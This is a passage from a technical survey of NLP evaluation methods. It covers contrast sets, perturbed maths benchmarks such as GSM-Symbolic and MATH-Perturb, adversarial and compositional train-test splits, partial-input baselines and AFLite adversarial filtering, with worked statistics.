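Consistency can never exceed either of the two accuracies, so a low figure may only reflect low accuracy. When each original has exactly one edit, a simple calculation helps separate the two. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the originals, $b$ the accuracy on the edits, and $c$ the consistency. If errors on the two versions were independent, $c$ would equal $a \times b$. Whatever the pattern of errors, it must lie within these limits:

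$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \le c \le \min(a, b)$$

If consistency is above the product, the model tends to get both versions right or both wrong, as it would if some passages were hard in any version. If consistency is below the product, the model tends to get one version right and the other wrong.

| Dataset | Lowest possible (%) | Expected if independent (%) | Observed (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
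| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| English parsing | 10.7 | 29.8 | 17.3 | 46.0 |

The IMDb result doesn't establish that the errors were independent, even though the observed consistency is close to the expected figure. The observed 77.8 is slightly below the lowest value that the two accuracies allow, so the three published figures can't all describe exactly the same pairs of reviews. Even without that discrepancy, accuracies this high leave consistency so little room to vary that it would be close to the expected figure whether or not the errors were independent. The PERSPECTRUM result is also close to the product and has the same weakness.

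The result for parsing is much more informative. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase describes the talks. If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase describes how they demanded them. All 150 pairs have this form, and the phrase always depends on a different word in each version. The percentages correspond to the following counts.

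| Parser's result on a pair | Observed pairs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 26 | 45 |
| Only the original right | 71 | 52 |
| Only the edit right | 43 | 24 |
| Both versions wrong | 10 | 29 |

A parser that ignored the words after "with" and always attached the phrase to "talks" would get one version of the pair right and the other wrong. If it treated every pair this way, its two accuracies would add up to 100% and its consistency would be zero. The real parser got exactly one version right in 114 of the 150 pairs, and its accuracies add up to 110.7%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it usually attaches the phrase to whichever of "demanded" and "talks" is more strongly associated with "with", whatever follows. The counts fit this explanation well, although a parser can also make an error by attaching the phrase to some third word. The real parser got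 both versions right in about one pair in six, so it doesn't ignore the rest of the phrase entirely.

This pattern would not have been visible from either accuracy alone. A parser with the same two accuracies, but whose errors on the original and edited sentences were independent, would have had a more general problem with these sentences. The originals were already difficult for the parser, which had 64.7% accuracy on them, compared with about 79% on prepositions in general.

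Consistency figures from sets of different sizes aren't comparable, because a model has more chances to fail in a larger set. NLVR2 has about two edits for each original. If errors were independent, accuracies of 76.4% on the originals and 61.1% on the edits would give a consistency of about $0.764 \times 0.611^2$, or 29%. The observed consistency is 30.1%, so it adds little to the two accuracies. BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, has nearly five edits per original. The same rough calculation gives about 17%, but the observed consistency is 59.0%, which suggests that the model's errors were concentrated in a minority of the sets.

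### Why passing proves less than failing

A wrong answer on a correctly labelled edit shows that the model's boundary differs from the true one at that point. Experts can write only a few of the possible edits, so a model that answers all the written ones correctly may still differ from the true boundary elsewhere in the area. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat a score on a contrast set as an upper bound on how well the model matches the true boundary nearby. They point out that ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation.

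One IMDb edit shows how a model could pass without the intended skill. It changes a reviewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" into one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy". A program that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words could label both versions correctly and still misread a review that calls a film "not the least bit funny". Gardner and colleagues take the high consistency on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM as a sign that models already handle the targeted phenomena relatively well. They may be right, but their own reasoning implies that these scores are not enough to establish it.

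### Mathematics problems with new names and numbers

Mathematics problems are easy to edit because new numbers change the answer but not the steps that lead to it, so anyone who knows the method can calculate the new answer. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, into templates that keep each problem's structure but treat its names and numbers as variables. The templates include conditions that keep the answer sensible, such as requiring a total to divide evenly. They generated 50 versions of each problem and arranged them as 50 test sets of 100 problems.

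Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models on new versions of GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers. All the models scored lower on average than on the originals, though the drop was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied across the 50 sets of new versions, with a gap of more than 12 points between the best and worst for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers suggested that GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data, and that models imitate solution steps they have seen before instead of reasoning formally.

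The models always chose the most probable next word, so a model whose success depended only on the type of problem would have scored the same on every set. The variation shows that names and numbers affect which problems a model solves, but its size isn't surprising. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each of 100 problems, its score would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

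The average drop has also attracted statistical criticism. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used GSM-Symbolic as a case study in 2025, and Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the original open-weight models. For each model they estimated

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Variant} + u_{\text{template}},$$

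where Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, and $u_{\text{template}}$ allows some templates to be harder than others. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then measures the effect of the edit. It was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models, even before any correction for running 20 tests.

A non-significant result doesn't mean that a model had no drop, because a test with only 100 originals could easily miss a real drop of a few points. The drops across many models aren't independent evidence either, since all the models faced the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, every model would tend to do worse on the new ones.

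Długosz and colleagues found that the original questions may be easier because their numbers are generally smaller than those in the new versions, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them in the same range. Once Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect of the edit was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also asked the models to write a Python function, which left the arithmetic to the computer. The drop then disappeared for phi-2, a small Microsoft model, which suggests that weak arithmetic had caused it. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned in training. All eight are older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

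The effect is small on a more recent model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and edited GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in words, it solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the edited versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the edited version in 5, so it must have solved both in 961 pairs, or 96.1%, compared with the 94.6% expected if errors were independent. The model tended to miss the same problems in both versions. Of its 34 errors on edited problems, 16 were on problems it had also missed in the original, so the new names and numbers probably didn't cause those 16 errors.

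Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key. In one problem, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long and already owns 17 flowers. Each flower is a foot wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She buys the rest at $6 each. The key gives the total as $342, which is right if there is one plant every 1.5 feet. The model consistently answered about $162, which is right if each plant takes up 2.5 feet, including its own width. The model's interpretation seems at least as natural, and Kutakh himself says such problems may be ambiguous.

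The 1,000 pairs come from at most 100 different originals, so a few awkward problems can account for many of the errors. GSM-Symbolic was also public before the model's training ended, so the training data may have included it.

Reporting changes in both directions, as Kutakh does, helps readers judge how many of the errors are due to the edit. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which applies new names and number formats to GSM8K problems, defines a "flip" as a pair in which the model solves the original but not the edit. A model that makes occasional random mistakes will produce some flips even if the edit has no effect. Flips suggest that the edit lowered accuracy only if they outnumber the pairs in which the model solves the edit but not the original.

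### Irrelevant sentences

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made a set called GSM-NoOp by adding a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On GSM-NoOp as a whole, one model's accuracy fell by more than 65%.

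The drop may depend on whether the added sentences are truly irrelevant. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, describes a new version of the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original GSM-NoOp data were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new sentences for 945 problems. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 problems whose added sentences it judged truly irrelevant. It removed, for example, a sentence about a reviewer later reclassifying three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

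This is good evidence that unfair edits can produce a large drop, but it doesn't prove that they caused the original drop. The kiwi problem, for example, has a clear answer. The filter may also have removed some fair problems, since a sentence that one language model labels ambiguous is probably more likely to mislead others. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged the sentences, they often disagreed, with one keeping 12% and the other 36%. Human judges would be a better check.

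Automatic checks of other edits have similar limits. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers before and after each edit. Typically, fewer than 10% of answers stayed the same when the numbers changed, while often more than 95% did when only the wording changed. This confirms that the edits usually had the intended kind of effect, but it doesn't show that the changed answers were correct.

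### Edits that require a different method

Changing the numbers in a problem usually leaves the method the same, so a model can succeed by repeating a solution it has learned. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognize when that solution no longer applies. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American high-school competition problems, and had 12 PhD students write two short edits of each, both of which change the answer. The "simple" edit can be solved with the original method, while the "hard" edit requires a different one. A second student checked each new answer.

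| Model | Original (%) | Same method (%) | Different method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

All 18 models tested did worse on the hard edits. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how current models would do.

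The simple edits are most useful for detecting memorized problems. Huang and colleagues edited problems from both the training and test parts of MATH. On problems from the training part, the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, an open model specialized in mathematics, fell from 32.3% to 7.3% after the simple edits. On problems from the test part, it rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Both parts received the same kind of edits, so the most likely explanation is that the model had learned solutions to particular training problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed a milder form of this pattern.

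Some benchmark builders now make such edits before release. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) changes the names, numbers and wording of olympiad problems, and sometimes adds distracting information, to keep models from relying on memorized answers. This makes the benchmark score more trustworthy, but the score alone doesn't show how much a model would have gained from seeing the original problems.

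The drop on the hard edits is more difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, but didn't measure how much harder people found them. A model could use a method that suits the changed problem and still make a mistake because the problem is harder.

Individual errors provide better evidence. One original problem asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten at a round table, were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard edit, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six orders meet this condition, so the answer is 1/36. In one solution, Claude 3.5 Sonnet restated the new condition correctly, reduced it to "all three must be sitting consecutively", and answered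 1/12. It got the problem wrong in 10 of 20 attempts and made this mistake in 3 of those 10.

Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on hard edits of problems where the model had solved the original or the simple edit. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to applying a remembered method or assumption where it didn't fit. The percentages are very rough because the samples are so small, but they suggest that memorized methods explain some of the failures and general difficulty explains many of the others.

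Huang and colleagues also gave models the original problem and its solution as a worked example before the edited problem. This helped nearly all the models on problems with simple edits. On problems with hard edits, it corrected some errors but caused new ones, and most models had a net gain of less than 5 points.

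## What do adversarial train–test splits measure?

Researchers can also make a test harder by redrawing the split between training and test data, without writing or editing any examples. Splits that make the two sets as different as possible drew attention in NLP during a dispute about whether ordinary splits give trustworthy results.

### Standard splits and random splits

Many NLP datasets come with a standard split, a fixed division into training, development and test data that everyone uses. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) examined the split of Wall Street Journal articles that developers of part-of-speech taggers had long used. These programs label each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that years of reuse had led researchers to overfit to this split without noticing.

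Gorman and Bedrick retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018 on the standard split and then on 20 random splits of the same data. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than LAPOS (97.35% to 97.22%). On the random splits, it was significantly better only once and did worse twice. On a re-annotated version of much of the data, it did worse in 14 of the 20 splits. Most of the other rankings held up. They recommended that researchers use several random splits when they compare systems.

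This advice is about which of two systems is better. It doesn't imply that a score on a random split predicts accuracy on new text, and the taggers scored slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. Gorman and Bedrick suggest this happened because they shuffled individual sentences. The word "asbestos", for example, occurs 15 times in one training article but only once in the standard test set. A random split scatters that article's sentences across the training and test sets, so the test data become more like the training data.

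### Splitting by distance

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also overstate models' performance, even on new text of the same kind. They recommended testing on several independently collected samples or, where that isn't feasible, using splits that make the test data as different as possible from the training data.

They measured the difference by the Wasserstein distance. If two sets of points are two piles of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose six sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 words are split evenly between training and test. If the training sentences have 4, 8 and 12 words, each length has to move by two words to match the test sentences, so the distance is 2. If the three shortest sentences go into training and the three longest into the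 test, the distance is 6, the largest possible.

With six sentences, a program can try all 20 splits. With 1,000 sentences, of which 100 go into the test set, there are more than $10^{139}$. Finding the worst split is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find it quickly in a large dataset. Søgaard and colleagues therefore used an approximation:

1. They represented each sentence as a point in a feature space, that is, as a list of numbers.
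2. They built a ball tree from the Wasserstein distances between the points. A ball tree groups nearby points into nested balls, so that a program can find a point's neighbours without comparing it with every other point.
3. They picked a random point as the centre, or centroid, of the test set.
4. They made its $k$ nearest neighbours the test set and used the rest for training and validation.
5. They did this five times and averaged the results.

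The test set is then a cluster of similar sentences, with few sentences like them in the training data. But the procedure doesn't look for the most distant cluster. In the example above, a test set made up of the eight-word sentence and its two nearest neighbours would be only about 3.3 from the remaining sentences. Averaging over five runs makes the result depend less on the choice of centroid, but the average is still not a worst case.

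### How well the splits predict results on new data

Søgaard and colleagues compared the splits on seven tasks. For each task they also used a new sample that any user would expect a decent model to handle, such as tweets from the day after the training tweets ended or news from a different agency. They also tried a simpler split by length, which put roughly the longest 10% of sentences in the test set.

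Since some samples are harder than others, they reported error reduction, the share of a baseline's errors that the model eliminates:

$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

Here $p_s$ is the system's performance and $p_b$ is the performance of the baseline, which was random guessing for most tasks. A perfect system has an $r$ of 1, and a system no better than the baseline has an $r$ of 0. In the swapped-words task, a classifier based on BERT decides whether two neighbouring words in a sentence have changed places. If guessing is right half the time, an $r$ of 0.808 on this task means an accuracy of about 90%, and an $r$ of 0.450 means about 73%.

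| Task | Random split | Split by length | Adversarial split | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word from a sentence's representation | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Estimating translation quality (error, so lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |
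| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits still overestimated it on four (tagging, swapped words, translation quality and news) and underestimated it on the other three.

The adversarial splits came closest, on average, to the results on new samples, with a mean squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.015 for the splits by length and 0.030 for the random splits. Most of the advantage over random splits comes from the two tasks that test BERT's sentence representations (identifying words and detecting swaps). Without these tasks, the error is about 0.005 for random splits and 0.004 for adversarial ones, based on the rounded figures in the table. The adversarial splits were closer than the random ones on five of the seven tasks, but they greatly underestimated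 performance on the emoji task.

Søgaard and colleagues also found that a random split can rank models in the wrong order, which is directly relevant to Gorman and Bedrick's proposal. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their tagger, its score on random splits fell from 0.962 to 0.952, but on the new sample the simpler tagger did slightly better than the full one, scoring 0.930 compared with 0.927.

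No split of old data can fully stand in for new data, partly because language changes and a split can't test a model on, say, a spelling that the old data doesn't contain. Søgaard and colleagues trained one headline-writing model on news from 1994–1998 and another on news from 1999–2003, then tested both on news from 2004. The model trained on older news scored 0.161 for matching two-word sequences in the real headlines, and the other scored 0.208. Newspapers had increasingly dropped the dots from "U.S.", for instance, but the model trained on older news still tended to put them in.

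### Why a later study favoured random splits

Liu and Dorr (2024) came to a different conclusion in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*. They studied morphological segmentation, which divides a word into its meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They tested four types of model on 19 languages, including ten that are indigenous or endangered.

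For each language, they set aside 10% to 50% of the words as a "new" test sample. They divided the rest into training and evaluation sets, either at random or so as to maximize the Wasserstein distance between the word parts in the two sets. A split gives a good estimate if the score on its evaluation set is close to the score on the new sample.

When Liu and Dorr drew the new samples at random, each of the four models had the same average F1 score on the random splits as on the new samples, to two decimal places. Adversarial splits underestimated the scores by about 0.05. When they drew the new samples adversarially, random splits overestimated the scores by 0.15 and adversarial splits by 0.09.

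The first of these results largely follows from the design, since two random parts of the same dataset should resemble each other. It doesn't contradict Søgaard and colleagues, whose new samples came from other sources or later periods. Both studies suggest that a split gives a good estimate when its test data differ from its training data about as much as the new data will. Søgaard and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to a model that will be used on next year's text or another newspaper's. Liu and Dorr's random condition better matches the case of a linguist who has segmented half of a word list and wants a program to segment the rest.

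The two studies also differ in their tasks, languages, models and amounts of data, so the origin of the new samples may not fully explain their disagreement. Liu and Dorr had as few as 595 words for one language, and they caution against extending their conclusion to other tasks.

Their results on rankings give some support to Gorman and Bedrick. With random new samples, the ranking of the four models stayed the same in 91.5% of cases for random splits and 90.3% for adversarial ones. With adversarial new samples, the figures were 78.7% and 75.8%. Random splits preserved the ranking slightly more often, even when they were worse at predicting the scores themselves. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the comparison of rankings to several datasets, using repeated splits to estimate how likely one tagger is to outperform another, or to be practically equivalent to it.

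In their 2026 review, Dhar, Søgaard and colleagues conclude that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. Researchers can at least report how far apart the training and test sets are. *MSAlign* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, measures this as the Wasserstein distance for several kinds of split, relative to a random split. It warns that very strict splits may create a larger difference than a model would meet in practice.

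### New combinations of familiar parts

A drop in performance on a distance-based split is hard to explain, because the test sentences may differ from the training sentences in vocabulary, length, topic and grammar at once. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) isolates one kind of difference with a split that tests compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts.

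They call the parts "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". Suppose the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". Suitable test questions would be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". These use the same names, verbs and question forms, but in new combinations.

Keysers and colleagues compare the frequencies of atoms or compounds in training, $p_k$, with those in the test, $q_k$, by a divergence between 0 and 1:

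$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

For atoms they set $\alpha = 0.5$, so the divergence is low only when the frequencies in training and test are similar. For compounds they set $\alpha = 0.1$, which gives more weight to whether a compound occurs in training than to how often it occurs. For example, suppose a test set contains two compounds in proportions of 10% and 90%. If the proportions in training are reversed, the compound divergence is only about 0.15. If the more common test compound never occurs in training, the divergence rises to about 0.87.

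A program builds a split by starting with empty training and test sets and adding examples to each in turn. At each step it picks the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example to escape a poor arrangement. In a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split, the program maximizes the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

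This requires a record of the parts used to build each example. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated their own dataset, CFQ, from 443 rules. It contains 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query that the model has to produce. The rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules are the compounds.

| Model | Random split (%) | MCD splits (%) |
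|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 |

These models were trained from scratch on about 96,000 examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the low scores. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11–22%. A common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, given a question about which spouse of a film producer had executive-produced and edited three films, the best model left the executive producing out of its query.

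Two MCD splits with nearly the same divergence can still differ greatly in difficulty. The models scored between 29% and 37% on the first split that Keysers and colleagues made, far above their averages across all the MCD splits, so the others must have been much harder. The method also captures differences between training and test compounds that simpler splits can miss. Splitting CFQ so that no query pattern appears in both the training and test sets, as in the query-based split of GeoQuery, gives a compound divergence of only 0.008, compared with about 0.7 for the MCD splits.

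### Compositional splits and pretrained models

These splits are harder to interpret for large language models. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, point out that a model's pretraining data may already contain the test combinations, a problem they call "combination leakage". Researchers can keep "Who produced Inception?" out of the fine-tuning data, but not out of the web pages the developer already collected for pretraining. A high score may therefore reflect combinations that appeared in pretraining. A low score is still informative, since leakage should make the test easier.

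Researchers continue to use such splits, and some models still do badly on them. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that Gemma3-1B, a small pretrained model from Google, had high accuracy after fine-tuning when the training and test data shared all their classes of equivalent compositions, and low accuracy when they shared none. When a model is difficult to fine-tune, researchers often put training examples in the prompt instead. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) studies how to choose these examples. Its tests include length and template splits of GeoQuery and ten splits of a synthetic dataset, COVR-10, each of which keeps certain local structures out of the training data.

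Xu and colleagues propose a test without a train–test split. They show the model all 16 examples of a small puzzle, in which a string of four letters determines a pattern on a four-by-four grid, and ask it for a Python program that reproduces them. A program gets a high score out of 100 if it is correct and uses a compact rule. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 95.7. When each letter controlled four randomly placed cells, it scored 0.7, because although these programs made almost no errors, they were about as long as a list of all 16 examples. The method tests whether a model can find a rule, which is a different skill from applying one to unseen combinations.

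### Splitting by what a model can do with part of the input

The Hard subset of SNLI contains the test examples that the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues got wrong. It doesn't depend on the distance between training and test data, and the training data are unchanged. Gururangan and colleagues considered removing the Easy examples from the training data too, but warned that a model needs some of them. An example may be easy because "animal" is common in entailments, but still teach the model that a dog is an animal.

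Which examples count as hard depends on how researchers look for artifacts. An example can be in the Hard subset because its cues point to the wrong label, or because it has no useful cues and the classifier guessed wrong. *HypoNLI* (2020) counts an example as hard only if all the cues detected in it point away from the correct label. With this rule and a strict threshold for what counts as a cue, the easy and hard sets together contain only 2,087 of the nearly 10,000 SNLI test examples.

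The Hard examples can still contain artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by making a version of SNLI with three copies of every example, one for each label, and replacing each premise with the name of the label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, because the same hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels. But a model that sees both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

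A classifier that saw only the premise would discover this trick, so Feng and colleagues also made a version that hides the label from both. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
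| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word predicts the label by itself. The two code words together determine the label, so a model can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in the real SNLI. Their BERT-based classifier scored 70.10% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. The net gain equals about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". Photograph captions often describe children smiling at the camera, and the classifier correctly answered "contradiction".

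Feng and colleagues treat the gain as evidence of artifacts because they think the extra noun is useless to a person. That seems right for "camera" but less clear for "train", another of their examples, where the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. A train might well be a toy, so some of the gain may come from real information about the scene.

### Hiding the question from a large language model

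Large language models can take a similar test without any training. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options without the question, eight times per item and in random order. It chose correctly 38.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. He then removed every item it had answered correctly at least five times, and a few with too few readable answers, which left 8,128.

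On these items, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% without the question. A score below chance is unsurprising, since Ovcharov kept the items it did badly on. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. After correcting for models' preferences for particular letters, he found that four of 18 other models still did clearly better than chance: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rest were within about three points of chance. In adversarial filtering methods such as AFLite, difficulty also depends on the models used to filter the items.

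The format of the options also affects how well models score without the question. On LEXam, a collection of law exams with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, models scored no better than chance when the question was removed.

A model that succeeds without the question may still be using relevant knowledge. In one item from the Ukrainian examination, two options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the wording of the Civil Code, so a model that has learned the code can use it to choose that option. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes infer the missing question and then answer it. It recommends examining the models' written reasoning to distinguish these cases from those in which a flaw in the options reveals the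 answer.

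## Why is a set hardest for the model it was built against?

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored below chance on the examination questions that Ovcharov had used it to filter. Keeping the questions that a model gets wrong lowers that model's score regardless of its ability. How much this lowers another model's score depends on how many errors the two models share.

### What selection does to the scores

Suppose researchers keep only the test items that model A gets wrong. On the full pool, A answers a share $a$ of the items correctly, another model B answers a share $b$ correctly, and both are right on a share $p_{AB}$. The kept items make up $1 - a$ of the pool. B's correct answers among them make up $b - p_{AB}$ of the pool, because the researchers have discarded every item that both models got right. The scores on the kept set are therefore

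$$\text{score}_A = 0, \qquad \text{score}_B = \frac{b - p_{AB}}{1 - a}.$$

If the two models' errors are independent, $p_{AB} = ab$ and B's score reduces to $b$, its score on the full pool. B's score on the kept set falls as it shares more correct answers with A.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 items, three models each get 800 right. Model A shares 780 of its correct answers with a sibling, perhaps a copy trained from the same starting point with a different random seed, and 720 with an unrelated third model.

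| Model | Right on all 1,000 items | Of these, also right for A | Right on the 200 kept items | Score on the kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| Sibling of A | 800 | 780 | 20 | 10% |
| Unrelated model | 800 | 720 | 80 | 40% |

If its errors were independent of A's, the unrelated model would share only 640 correct answers with A and would score 80% on the kept items. It actually scores 40% because some items are hard for both models. The sibling scores 30 points lower because it also shares many of A's particular weaknesses.

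The three models are equally accurate on the full pool but score differently on the kept set, and their order depends on which model was the adversary. If the researchers had kept the unrelated model's errors instead, that model would have scored 0% and A would have scored 40%. A model that is more accurate on the full pool can also score lower on the kept set. For example, a sibling that got 850 items right, including 795 that A also got right, would score 27.5% on A's errors, compared with the unrelated model's 40%.

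### What selection does to wrong labels

Selection also raises the share of mislabeled items. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 items, or 3%, are mislabeled. A good model usually gives the true answer to such an item, which then counts as an error. If A is marked wrong on 27 of the 30, those 27 are among the 200 kept items and make up 13.5% of them. A model that gave the true answer to every item would score 97% on the full pool but only 86.5% on the kept set.

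The problem gets worse as the adversary improves. If A got 950 items right, the researchers would keep only 50, and the same 27 wrong labels would make up 54% of the set. A model that was always right would then score 46%.

### How AFLite filters a dataset

Researchers often use a less direct method than keeping the examples a model gets wrong. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes the examples whose labels are easy to predict from the adversary model's representation of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it for a set of commonsense problems. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) later developed a theory for it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* and tested it on several well-known datasets.

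They start from an ideal that is too expensive to compute. Let $D$ be the dataset, $\Phi$ the representation, and $M$ a family of simple classifiers. For any subset $S$, let $R(\Phi, S, M)$ be the accuracy that these classifiers can be expected to reach on examples they weren't trained on, using only $\Phi$. The ideal filter would find the subset of at least $n$ examples with the lowest $R$:

$$\underset{S \subset D,\ |S| \ge n}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ R(\Phi, S, M)$$

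There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes examples in rounds:

1. Researchers fine-tune the adversary model on a small part of the data (10% of the training examples for SNLI) and set that part aside.
2. They use this model to compute a representation of every remaining example.
3. They train a linear classifier on a random sample of the representations and use it to predict the labels of all the other examples. They repeat this with new random samples, 64 times in the usual settings for SNLI and MultiNLI.
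4. They give each example a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
5. They remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided the scores are at least 0.75.
6. They go back to step 3 with the examples that are left. They stop when too few examples reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

In symbols, if $E(i)$ is the collection of predictions for example $i$ and $y_i$ is its label, the predictability score is

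$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{|\{\hat{y} \in E(i) : \hat{y} = y_i\}|}{|E(i)|}.$$

An example that the classifiers label correctly in 45 out of 50 predictions scores 0.9, so it is a candidate for removal. An example with 30 correct predictions out of 50 stays for now, but its score may change in later rounds as other examples are removed.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which examples had shortcuts. They placed points of two classes in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed their class. AFLite removed many of the points with these features. A linear classifier then struggled again, while a more flexible one could still separate the classes by their position in the circles.

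Filtering SNLI with representations from RoBERTa-Large reduced it from about 550,000 examples to 182,000. Model accuracy reportedly fell from 92% to 62%, while human performance remained high.

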